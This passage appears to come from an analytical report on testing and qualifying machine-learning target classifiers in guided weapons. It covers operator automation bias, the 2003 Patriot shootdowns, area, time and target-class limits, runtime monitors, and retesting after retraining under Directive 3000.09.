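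In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The cadets' uncertainty range was 4.4 to 12.1 percent, so the 5 percent in the calculation is possible but optimistic.

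This experiment counted people as following wrong advice only if they switched to it. It did not count those who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm, although in a weapon that case would also end in a wrongful engagement. The two groups took part three years apart, so the difference between them may partly reflect wider experience with AI by 2025.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Telling operators that a classifier has passed its tests may therefore weaken the human check those tests relied on. Testing the classifier and the operator separately could miss this effect.

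A better classifier can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If developers cut a classifier's error rate from 2 to 1 percent and operators then accepted 10 percent of false cues instead of 5, the combined error rate would stay at 0.1 percent.

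Professional users also accept false cues. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty American service members whose training included finding threats on the seabed in sonar images. In some sessions, software circled likely targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each cue. They had up to three hours per session, so time pressure was low. They accepted 27 percent of the false cues when rested, and 21 and 23 percent in two later sessions during about 24 hours without sleep. They also rejected between 17 and 22 percent of the correct cues.

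Rejecting correct cues reduces the share of real targets attacked, which is the other half of a seeker's requirement. If a classifier detects 90 percent of tanks and the operator rejects 22 percent of its correct cues, the pair attacks only 70 percent of the tanks, unless the operator finds some of the others unaided. In the sonar experiment, the rested participants found 79 percent of the targets both with and without the software.

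The highest rate comes from the least realistic task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. These figures imply that when the robot disagreed with a correct answer, participants gave it up about 53 percent of the time. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not model military procedure. However, it resembles the position of an operator who has had only a glimpse of a vehicle and cannot look again.

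The table applies these rates to the example, as if operators accepted a seeker's false cues equally often.

| Group whose rate is used | False cues accepted | Wrongful engagements with a 2% classifier | Clean classifier runs needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the calculation | 5% | 0.1% | 149 |
| Cadets identifying aircraft | 8.3% | 0.17% | 248 |
| Civilians identifying aircraft | 18.2% | 0.36% | 544 |
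| Rested sonar operators | 27% | 0.54% | About 800 |
| People advised by a random robot | 53% | 1.1% | About 1,590 |

Even in the last row, the classifier needs only about half as many runs as one that acts alone. But the programme would also have to show that its own operators perform no worse than those in the row it chose.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The few of the nine that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none gave experts tasks that suited them. The sonar result is evidence against the idea that expertise removes the problem, although those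 participants knew the targets were simulated.

Operators can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

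The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by rules that engineers wrote, and can fire automatically or on an operator's decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

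In 2004, the British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss described how the human check failed. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms.

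A person decided to fire but had almost no information they could use to challenge the classification. A test in which operators had good communications links and reviewed tracks at their own pace would have shown a much higher rate of caught errors than this crew could achieve.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a month within reach of up to 62 Patriot units, possibly giving the system millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If 0.1 percent of those observations had led to a wrongful engagement, there would have been thousands of them. The panel wanted changes to the software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

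Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend troops and bases against sudden missile attack, as Patriot does. The exemption has a good reason, since people under attack can die while waiting for a careful human decision. But it also means that the review does not apply where there is the least time for a human check.

### Lighter testing or joint testing

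Arithmetic is not the only argument for testing the classifier less strictly when a person decides. Operators may know things that the classifier does not, for example that a friendly convoy is due on the road or that the village has a bus service. A person is also accountable for the attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. In aviation, EASA similarly applies some objectives only once the machine has more authority.

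However, accountability does not make the operator better at spotting a disguised lorry, so the calculation should include the operator's ability to catch errors but not their responsibility for them.

Critics argue that testers must measure the person and the machine together. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who rushes through a list of targets from an accompanying drone and overlooks a civilian aircraft on it. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In June, after President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing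 or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Doing both would be worse than doing either alone, because lighter testing relies on that judgement.

Experiments outside weapons support one of the critics' points, that a good person and a good machine do not necessarily do better together than either does alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019), 120 people searched images for armed individuals. Help from a neural network reduced their false alarms, but the weaker searchers did no better with its help than the network did alone.

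People may also check a classifier's output least carefully when its confidence is high. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This would be risky for a seeker, because a classifier can label an ambulance as a lorry with 94 percent confidence, and could label a bus as an armoured carrier with the same confidence.

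The critics have the better argument about method, although their approach is expensive. If testers flew the whole system past non-targets with an operator watching, they would again need 2,995 clean runs. A cheaper design would keep the two-part calculation but measure the second part on the classifier's real mistakes. Testers would collect false cues from captive flights and show them to ordinary operators on the display they would use in combat, with the same time limit and radio traffic and no extra information.

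The test should also use a realistic mix of true and false cues. In the example of one tank among 50 lorries, slightly more than half of the cues were false, so an operator would have good reason to doubt them. With 50 tanks and one lorry, the same classifier would produce only about one false cue in 2,250, and the operator may have stopped checking long before it appears. Evaluators would learn little about the second situation from a test in which half of the cues are false.

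This design still needs many flights. Even if all of SDB II's 2,260 captive runs had flown past non-targets, a classifier with a 2 percent error rate would have produced only about 45 false cues. Testers could show each cue to 20 operators, but the 900 answers would not be 900 independent trials, because if one operator mistakes a lorry for a target, others probably will too.

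## Limiting area, time and target class when the classifier is not qualified

A less accurate classifier can meet the same requirement if an operator rejects its false cues. A commander can achieve a similar effect by controlling what comes into the seeker's view. A seeker that mistakes every bus for a tank will not attack a bus in a desert area where no buses go. An armed force can therefore field a seeker whose error rate nobody has demonstrated by limiting where, when and against what targets crews may use it.

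### Vehicles met, times the error rate

The expected number of wrongful declarations in one attack is the density of non-targets multiplied by the area the seeker searches and by the share of non-targets it misidentifies. If there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the seeker misidentifies 2 percent of those it meets, a search of ten square kilometres gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.1 expected wrongful declarations, or about one in every ten attacks. A search of one square kilometre gives 0.01.

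The same formula gives the highest misidentification rate the classifier is permitted. If the armed force accepts 0.01 wrongful declarations per attack, that rate is 0.01 divided by the number of civilian vehicles in the area. The formula for clean runs then gives the number of trials needed to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the classifier meets it.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles in it, on average | Permitted misidentification rate | Clean runs needed |
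|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 5 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 1 km² | 0.5 | 2% | 149 |
| 0.1 km² | 0.05 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.02 km² | 0.01 | 100% | None |

The limits in the last row require no evidence about vehicle recognition, because even if the classifier called every vehicle a tank, the weapon would encounter an average of only 0.01 civilian vehicles per attack. But the search area of 0.02 square kilometres is equivalent to a square about 140 metres on each side, and a crew that can place it over the target knows the target's position almost well enough to use a bomb guided to fixed coordinates.

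The formula covers only vehicles. A seeker may also report a target where there is only a barn or a boulder, and the number of these false alarms grows with the area searched. At the earlier example's rate of 0.1 per square kilometre, a search of ten square kilometres produces an average of one false alarm per attack, ten times the number of misidentified vehicles.

A smaller search area reduces the number of civilian vehicles exposed for each tank found only if reconnaissance tells the crew where to search. If a tank could be anywhere in the ten square kilometres, a bomb that searches one of them has a one in ten chance of finding it. Ten bombs that divide the area between them expose the same five civilian vehicles to the same classifier as one bomb that searches it all.

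### The acquisition basket

Crews limit the area mainly through the acquisition basket, by choosing where the seeker switches on. Software can also discard any detection outside a set boundary.

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a homing munition that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the basket are those an operator selected. The directive gives no figure for that probability. If civilian vehicles are scattered at random at an average of 0.5 per square kilometre, the chance that a basket contains none is 0.7 percent at 10 square kilometres, 61 percent at 1 and 95 percent at 0.1. The seeker may mistake a passing lorry for a tank, even though a lawyer could argue that the lorry is not a "target" and so doesn't count under the directive.

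Navigation error can put the basket in the wrong place. Suppose planners choose a quiet square, one kilometre on each side, and the weapon's position may be wrong by up to 200 metres in any direction. The seeker still searches one square kilometre, but the planners don't know exactly which one, so they have to know the traffic in a square 1.4 kilometres on each side. That is nearly twice the area, and it may include a main road they meant to avoid. If the weapon loses satellite navigation, its inertial unit's error grows with time, so the area they have to know is largest at the end of a long glide.

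The search area grows faster when the target is moving. A truck driving at 10 metres a second could be anywhere within 600 metres after one minute, an area of 1.1 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is 4.5 square kilometres. Correct datalink updates shrink it again, but wrong ones send the bomb to search an area that nobody has checked, even if it navigates perfectly. In the operational tests of SDB II, ground controllers used several different datalink kits, and DOT&E found that wrong targeting data reached the weapon because the controllers were unfamiliar with them.

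In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, even inside the area the commander set. If the tanks could drive at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction, they might be anywhere in about 140 square kilometres. At the density and error rate above, a swarm searching that whole area would encounter 70 civilian vehicles and make 1.4 wrongful declarations.

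### Time windows

A timer is easy to build and test, and it limits how many vehicles can drive into the area while the seeker is searching. Suppose one road crosses the square kilometre, 30 civilian vehicles an hour use it, and each takes a minute to cross. On average 0.5 are present at any moment, as before, but the total number that pass through grows with the length of the search.

| Length of search | Civilian vehicles met | Wrongful declarations at 2% | Clean runs needed to stay at 0.01 |
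|---|---|---|---|
| A single moment | 0.5 | 0.01 | 149 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 0.02 | 299 |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 | 0.11 | 1,647 |
| 1 hour | 30.5 | 0.61 | 9,136 |

A weapon that circles over one square kilometre for ten minutes encounters more civilian vehicles than a bomb that scans ten square kilometres once. It also scans each vehicle more times, which creates more chances of misidentification.

Timers rarely fail, but a weapon can still cause harm when its time runs out. The preset detonation of a Sensor Fuzed Weapon projectile, for example, is safe only if nobody is underneath. Information about a target can also become outdated before the time limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a civilian lorry an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is being used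 that way.

### Target class

Limiting the target class reduces the misidentification rate, not the number of vehicles the weapon meets. In the made-up confusion matrix, restricting a weapon from tanks and armoured carriers to tanks alone reduces the share of lorries it misidentifies from 6 percent to 2 percent.

This limit is weak because the classifier itself enforces it. If nobody has demonstrated the classifier's error rate, nobody knows that the rate for tanks alone is 2 percent. The limit is more secure when the permitted targets differ physically from everything else in the area. Just Security mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that attacks radar transmitters. It is unlikely to attack a lorry, which gives off no radar signal, although airports have radars too. Similarly, according to the ICRC, a weapon that responds to the signature of a particular military submarine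 is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. By contrast, one that targets the utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

### Exclusion zones

An exclusion zone is an area, such as a hospital and its surroundings, in which a weapon must not attack even if its seeker finds a target there. Zones can protect many civilian vehicles while excluding little of the search area. Suppose four-fifths of the traffic in the square kilometre is on one road. A zone 50 metres wide along the road covers 5 percent of the area and cuts the expected wrongful declarations from 0.01 to 0.002, but it also protects any tank on the road. If the seeker's estimate of a vehicle's position can be wrong by 30 metres, the zone has to be 110 metres wide.

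In the operational tests on the F-15E, SDB II crews successfully used an exclusion zone and also overrode one to attack a target. But planning took more than 50 minutes per weapon on average, against a limit of five. DOT&E attributed much of this to slow, error-prone entry of cryptographic keys and to a "poor exclusion zone creation process". At 50 minutes each, eight bombs would take nearly seven hours to plan, and a crew with less time might draw fewer zones or leave them out. DOT&E reported only modest improvements in 2021 and still listed the zones as a problem in 2022.

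A zone protects only the places that planners know about, and a field clinic or a camp for displaced people may appear after they draw the map. SDB II crews can override a zone, so its protection also depends on their judgement.

### Abort links and automatic vetoes

SDB II's testers also demonstrated an abort command over the datalink, which helps only if the crew notices a mistake in time and the link works. If the link works in 90 percent of attacks and the crew notices half of the wrongful declarations in time, the command prevents 45 percent of them, a smaller reduction than halving the search area would give. In 2022, the first configuration planned for the F-35B had no datalink control after launch, which DOT&E expected to restrict the bomb's use heavily. The wrong keys and incompatible networks that spoiled Navy tests in fiscal year 2024 would also have blocked an abort command, although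 DOT&E reported that by then squadrons could load the right keys consistently.

Designers also have to choose what the weapon does when the link fails. If it attacks unless it receives a signal to stop, a mistaken attack will go ahead when the link is broken. If it attacks only after receiving a signal to continue, an enemy can protect its tanks by jamming the link.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other relevant limits that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, reviewers check before development starts that the design can meet these requirements.

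A program that enforces such a rule is a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates and can veto the classifier. Runtime monitors can enforce boundaries, time limits and exclusion zones. Engineers write the monitor's logic by hand, so they can test it with the methods used for rule-based seekers. For example, they can simulate one tank ten metres inside an exclusion zone and another ten metres outside, and check that the weapon ignores only the first.

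Engineers can also write a monitor that checks the classifier's answer against a physical measurement. Suppose it vetoes any "tank" that measures less than six metres long. That removes errors on cars and small vans, whatever the network has learned, as long as the measurement is correct. It does nothing about long lorries, so if all of the classifier's errors are on long lorries, the error rate of 2 percent does not change. But the engineers know about this gap in advance, unlike the gaps in what the network has learned.

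Every veto also rejects some real targets. If one tank in ten is half hidden and measures too short, a seeker that detects 90 percent of tanks attacks only 81 percent. The directive allows for this by aiming to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. A weapon should not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

### Who is in the area

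The formula relies on an estimated density of 0.5 vehicles per square kilometre. If the true density is 5, perhaps because it is market day, searching one square kilometre instead of ten only brings the expected number of wrongful declarations back to 0.1. The same statistics apply to evidence about traffic as to evidence about classifiers. If a drone looks at an area at 20 independent moments and sees no civilian vehicles, planners can be 95 percent confident only that one is present less than 14 percent of the time. To get that figure below 5 percent they need 59 independent looks, and looks from one morning are not independent.

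An average density can also mislead. A density of 0.5 could mean that the area is empty 99 percent of the time and has a convoy of 50 lorries the rest of the time. The long-run average is still 0.01 wrongful declarations per attack, but an attack while the convoy is there would produce one wrongful declaration on average. A commander with live pictures of the area can wait for the convoy to leave, but last week's traffic count would not show whether it is there.

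Limits also depend on people keeping to them under pressure. Pilots in the Gulf War moved away from the planned low-level attacks, and a software boundary is easier to change than an aircraft's altitude. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 orders commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must also verify that monitoring can detect changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could cause failures.

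Even so, it is often better to rely on these limits than on the classifier. Armed forces have experience in estimating traffic, measuring navigation error and drawing boundaries, and they can check all three before an attack. They have no comparable way to check whether a network has learned to recognise grass instead of the target. Relying on the limits works least well in towns, where there are far more vehicles and people and a small error in position can put a different street inside the basket.

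### Should limits be law?

The ICRC wants a treaty that would make such limits compulsory for autonomous weapons, which it says include sensor-fuzed munitions. Because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of a strike, the ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It thinks users can do this only with strict limits on target type, duration, area, scale and situation of use. The treaty would restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to places without civilians. The ICRC argues that this largely matches current practice, in which armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons away from civilians and under live supervision.

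In *Target profiles* (2020), the campaign group Article 36 also proposed legal duties covering the time, duration and location of use. Verdict's *autonomous weapon systems* quotes a report arguing that such controls can "at least compensate for the unpredictability" of the weapons.

The ICRC does not accept the formula's trade-off, in which a smaller area makes up for weaker evidence. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, however small the area. It also regards an attack as indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, or if the user doesn't know what else could trigger one. It does not specify what probability counts as "reasonably" expected. With an average of 0.01 wrongful declarations per attack, a single attack will probably harm no civilian vehicle, but the chance of at least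 one wrongful declaration in 100 attacks is about 63 percent.

Governments disagree about binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The United States and Russia were set to oppose opening negotiations on such rules at a United Nations conference in Geneva, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The conference ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks and no firm commitment to limits (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

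The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the main American objections. The United States holds that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. One attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could work where an enemy has cut communications, so that neither abort commands nor updates to the target's location can get through. A weapon that has to stop whenever it loses contact would have little military value there. This objection is strong against compulsory links but weaker against boundaries and timers, which need no radio.

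The United States has also argued that automatic identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Tight limits could then increase that harm, for example if a commander who may not use a guided weapon over a wide area fires unguided shells instead. But the argument assumes an accurate classifier, and nobody has demonstrated that an unqualified one is accurate. Under the formula, an armed force can justify only one square kilometre after 149 clean runs past a fair sample of lorries, but ten after 1,497.

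## Retesting after a software change or retraining

Test runs without a failure count only for the version of the seeker that flew them. The SDB II programme changed the bomb's software after failed releases, and the developers of a learned seeker will want to retrain it whenever an opponent introduces a new vehicle. After each change, testers have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. In regression testing, they rerun earlier tests on the new version and look for anything that used to work and now fails.

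Suppose engineers lower the temperature threshold in the made-up heat rule from 20 degrees to 18. A patch 25 or 15 degrees warmer than the ground gets the same answer as before. Answers can change only for patches between 18 and 20 degrees warmer that also meet the width and height conditions, so testers can concentrate their new runs there. This argument can be wrong, for example if the new code runs more slowly and delays the shot, so careful engineers also repeat all the bench tests, which costs little.

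If developers add 500 images of a new armoured carrier to a network's training data and retrain it, its answers for lorries may change too, because nearly every weight contributes to every answer. Similarly, in Shaya's radar experiments, adding images of 30 vehicle types at a new angle made the networks worse at recognising ten other types.

### How many answers change

Churn is the share of inputs for which two versions give different answers. It can vary widely for the same pair of accuracy scores. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), the old version is right 90 percent of the time and the new one 91 percent. Churn is 1 percent if the new version only corrects some of the old one's mistakes, but 19 percent if the two are never wrong on the same input.

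In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained the same network design five times on the same small photographs. Every network was about 91.7 percent accurate, but any two disagreed on about 8 percent of the test images, a measure called churn. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the images reduced churn to 3.7 percent. The remaining churn came from graphics processors, which don't always perform the same calculation in the same way, and it disappeared on ordinary processors. A seeker network that developers retrain from the same data is therefore a new network for test purposes, even if its average score is identical.

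For a weapon, the most worrying changes are negative flips, in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) counts them after updates that added new classes to an image classifier, much as a weapon programme might add a new vehicle type. The table covers only images of the old classes, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

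| Update | Error before | Error after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ordinary retraining | 25.6% | 28.4% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| First experiment, retraining designed to limit flips | 25.6% | 24.7% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Second experiment, ordinary retraining | 25.6% | 22.3% | 6.1% | 9.4% |

In the second experiment, the update broke about two answers for every three it corrected. The training in the middle row rewarded the new network for imitating the old one where the old one had been right, but the new network still did worse on 6 percent of the images. Much can change even when the average gain is small. In updates of language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the gain in performance was smaller.

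A new version that misidentifies fewer lorries in total will attack fewer of them, provided testers have measured the total in the conditions of use. But crews also learn which vehicles confuse their seeker, and an update can immediately make that knowledge wrong. In an aided system, testers would also have to remeasure how often operators accept false cues, because the new version's false cues will be on different lorries.

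Developers can partly predict which answers are likely to change when a network is retrained. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training a second network on a resampled version of the data and noting where the two disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, these disagreements were a better guide to the predictions most likely to flip than a single network's own uncertainty. Seeker testers could use the same method to choose which recordings to check first.

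### Why a fixed test set wears out

Suppose a seeker fails a test because it mistakes a canvas-covered lorry for a tank. The developers add canvas-covered lorries to the training data and retrain the seeker, which then passes the same test. The seeker may be better, but its score now partly measures whether the developers fixed the failures they had seen. The new version may be as likely as the old one to mistake a lorry carrying a crane, which was not in the test, for a tank. After ten rounds of retraining and repeating the test, even a perfect score is weak evidence that the seeker can handle unfamiliar lorries.

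Using a fresh sample for each update solves the problem, but ten updates with 299 new failure-free runs each would take 2,990 runs, or about 650 hours at SDB II's captive-carry pace.

A sealed test set makes retesting cheaper because several versions can be tested on the same recordings. An independent team could keep recordings of 528 lorries that no developer has seen, and tell the developers only whether a version identified every lorry correctly. The developers could submit up to ten versions, and the team would retire the set once a version passed. If the recordings are independent, a version that misidentifies 1 percent of lorries has a 0.5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is at most 5 percent. The developers can't adapt to particular lorries, because all they learn is that the last version failed.

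A seeker's output affects where it looks next, so recordings made with the old version may not show what the new version would have looked at. Sensor changes can also make old recordings useless.

Another reason to renew the test data is that opponents change their vehicles. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends regularly updating test data to reflect new conditions and threats. Scores from different years are then hard to compare, since the newer set may be harder. Testers can deal with this by also running the old version of the software on the new data.

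### Both versions on the same lorries

A paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same recordings, also takes fewer runs to detect a regression. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts the results of an update into four groups, and the made-up table below does the same for 400 lorries.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 384 | 8 |
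| Old version wrong | 1 | 7 |

The old version misidentified 8 lorries and the new one 15. If these totals had come from two separate sets of 400 lorries, the difference could easily have been luck, perhaps because the second set contained more difficult lorries. If the versions were equally good, each of the 23 mistakes would be about equally likely to come from either, and 23 coin tosses give 15 or more heads about 10 percent of the time.

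Testing both versions on the same lorries rules out the possibility that one version faced a harder set. The seven lorries that fooled both versions don't help to tell them apart. Of the nine that fooled only one version, eight fooled the new one. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur only 2 percent of the time, as often as a fair coin gives eight or more heads in nine tosses. To get equally strong evidence from separate sets, at the same error rates, testers would need about 900 lorries for each version.

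The calculation assumes that the nine lorries are independent. If the eight negative flips came from eight passes over the same lorry, they would be little more evidence than a single flip.

Testers can also search for flips before labelling anything, by running both versions on all stored captive-carry recordings and inspecting only the vehicles on which the answers differ. This misses the mistakes that both versions make, but the new version's misidentification rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of negative flips. If expensive tests put an upper limit of 1 percent on the old version's rate, and the new version shows no negative flips on 2,995 independent lorries, the new version's rate is below about 1.1 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence overall. For the edited heat rule, engineers could estimate the rate of negative flips by measuring with a thermometer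 what share of lorries are between 18 and 20 degrees warmer than the ground.

Some developers also keep the old network in the product. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that combine the old and new answers for each input. A weapon could attack only if both versions identify the target as a tank. In the example, the pair would misidentify only the seven lorries that both versions get wrong, fewer than either version alone. The weapon would also miss more tanks. If the old version detects 90 percent of tanks, the new one 92 percent, and both detect the same 87 percent, the weapon attacks only that 87 percent. It also could not attack a new type of target that the old network rejects.

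### Quick to reprogram, slow to approve

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for both fast changes and careful retesting. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms "on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must also verify that developers can do this quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use.

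After initial operational testing, however, any further change needs suitable testing to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive recommends automated tools, including simulation, wherever feasible. An autonomous weapon needs senior officials' approval again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what those officials approved.

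These demands are compatible, since a weapon can be easy to reprogram without every new version being fielded immediately. But being able to retrain a network in a day is of little use if testing the result takes a year. The directive gives no figure for "rapidly" and no criterion for "substantially", so much depends on how officials interpret those words.

The clauses also fit hand-written software better than retrained networks. DOT&E can order extra testing when a change creates a new operating state, and perhaps a full operational retest when it alters how the weapon moves between states. Adding a second search mode creates a new state. Retraining keeps the same states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, but may change how the seeker classifies any given vehicle. A programme office could conclude that little testing is necessary. It would be safer to treat the misidentification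 rate as a critical safety feature, which would put every retrained network under the clause.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

### Updates in wartime

The first phase of SDB II's operational testing took 11 months. By many accounts, drone makers in Ukraine change their software within weeks, often to get around new jamming. At the rate SDB II completed captive runs, 299 runs would take about 65 hours of seeker time, which would fit into a two-week cycle. Completing 2,995 runs would take ten times as long, nearly twice the hours in two weeks, so several aircraft would have to fly at once to finish within the cycle.

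The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to speed up an acquisition system that lags behind technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

Slow requalification also does harm. Suppose an opponent fits metal cages to its tanks, and the seeker's detection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. If requalification takes 11 months, the weapon will detect only half as many tanks as before during that time. The old version isn't qualified against caged tanks either, though its record with lorries still counts. In an emergency, testers could therefore accept weaker evidence about tanks and spend most of their time checking whether the new version misidentifies lorries that the old one got right. Lorries take priority because misidentifying one may kill its driver, while missing a tank wastes a drone.

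The harm a bad update can do also depends on the network's role. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, and onboard software could finish the attack if the radio link failed. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved. A faulty retraining of the V2U could send it after the wrong vehicle with no operator to stop it, so fast updates are much harder to justify for such a weapon.

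### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have a similar problem with software that reads scans, because manufacturers want to retrain it as data from more hospitals arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and the data and tests for each, and assesses the risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

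A plan for a seeker might allow developers to retrain on new images of the target types already approved. It would set the size of the sealed test and the number of negative flips on lorries that testers will tolerate, and name the official who signs off. A new target type, a different sensor or a wider area of use would fall outside the plan and need a full review. Directive 3000.09 seems to allow this, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The plan could help define that scope.

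Such a plan would also need a limit on accumulated change. If each update may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the misidentification rate, ten updates can raise it from 1 percent to 2 percent without breaking the rule. Testers should therefore compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that passed the full qualification.

The medical model has weaknesses in war. Hospitals, unlike armed forces, can often confirm later whether an answer was right and give developers correct labels. A plan can also cover only changes that someone foresaw, and an opponent will look for others.

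Retesting depends on government control over the supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A supplier that sent a retrained network to squadrons as a routine software patch would break that rule. The memorandum also orders annual reviews of Directive 3000.09, so the conditions for approving a modification may change during a weapon's service.

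### Watching the fielded version

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests collecting data logs and user feedback, running regular simulated missions, and having teams try to make the fielded system fail. It also recommends using the results to spot regressions and guide retraining. It warns that this work takes people and infrastructure, can disrupt operations, and creates data that the force must protect.

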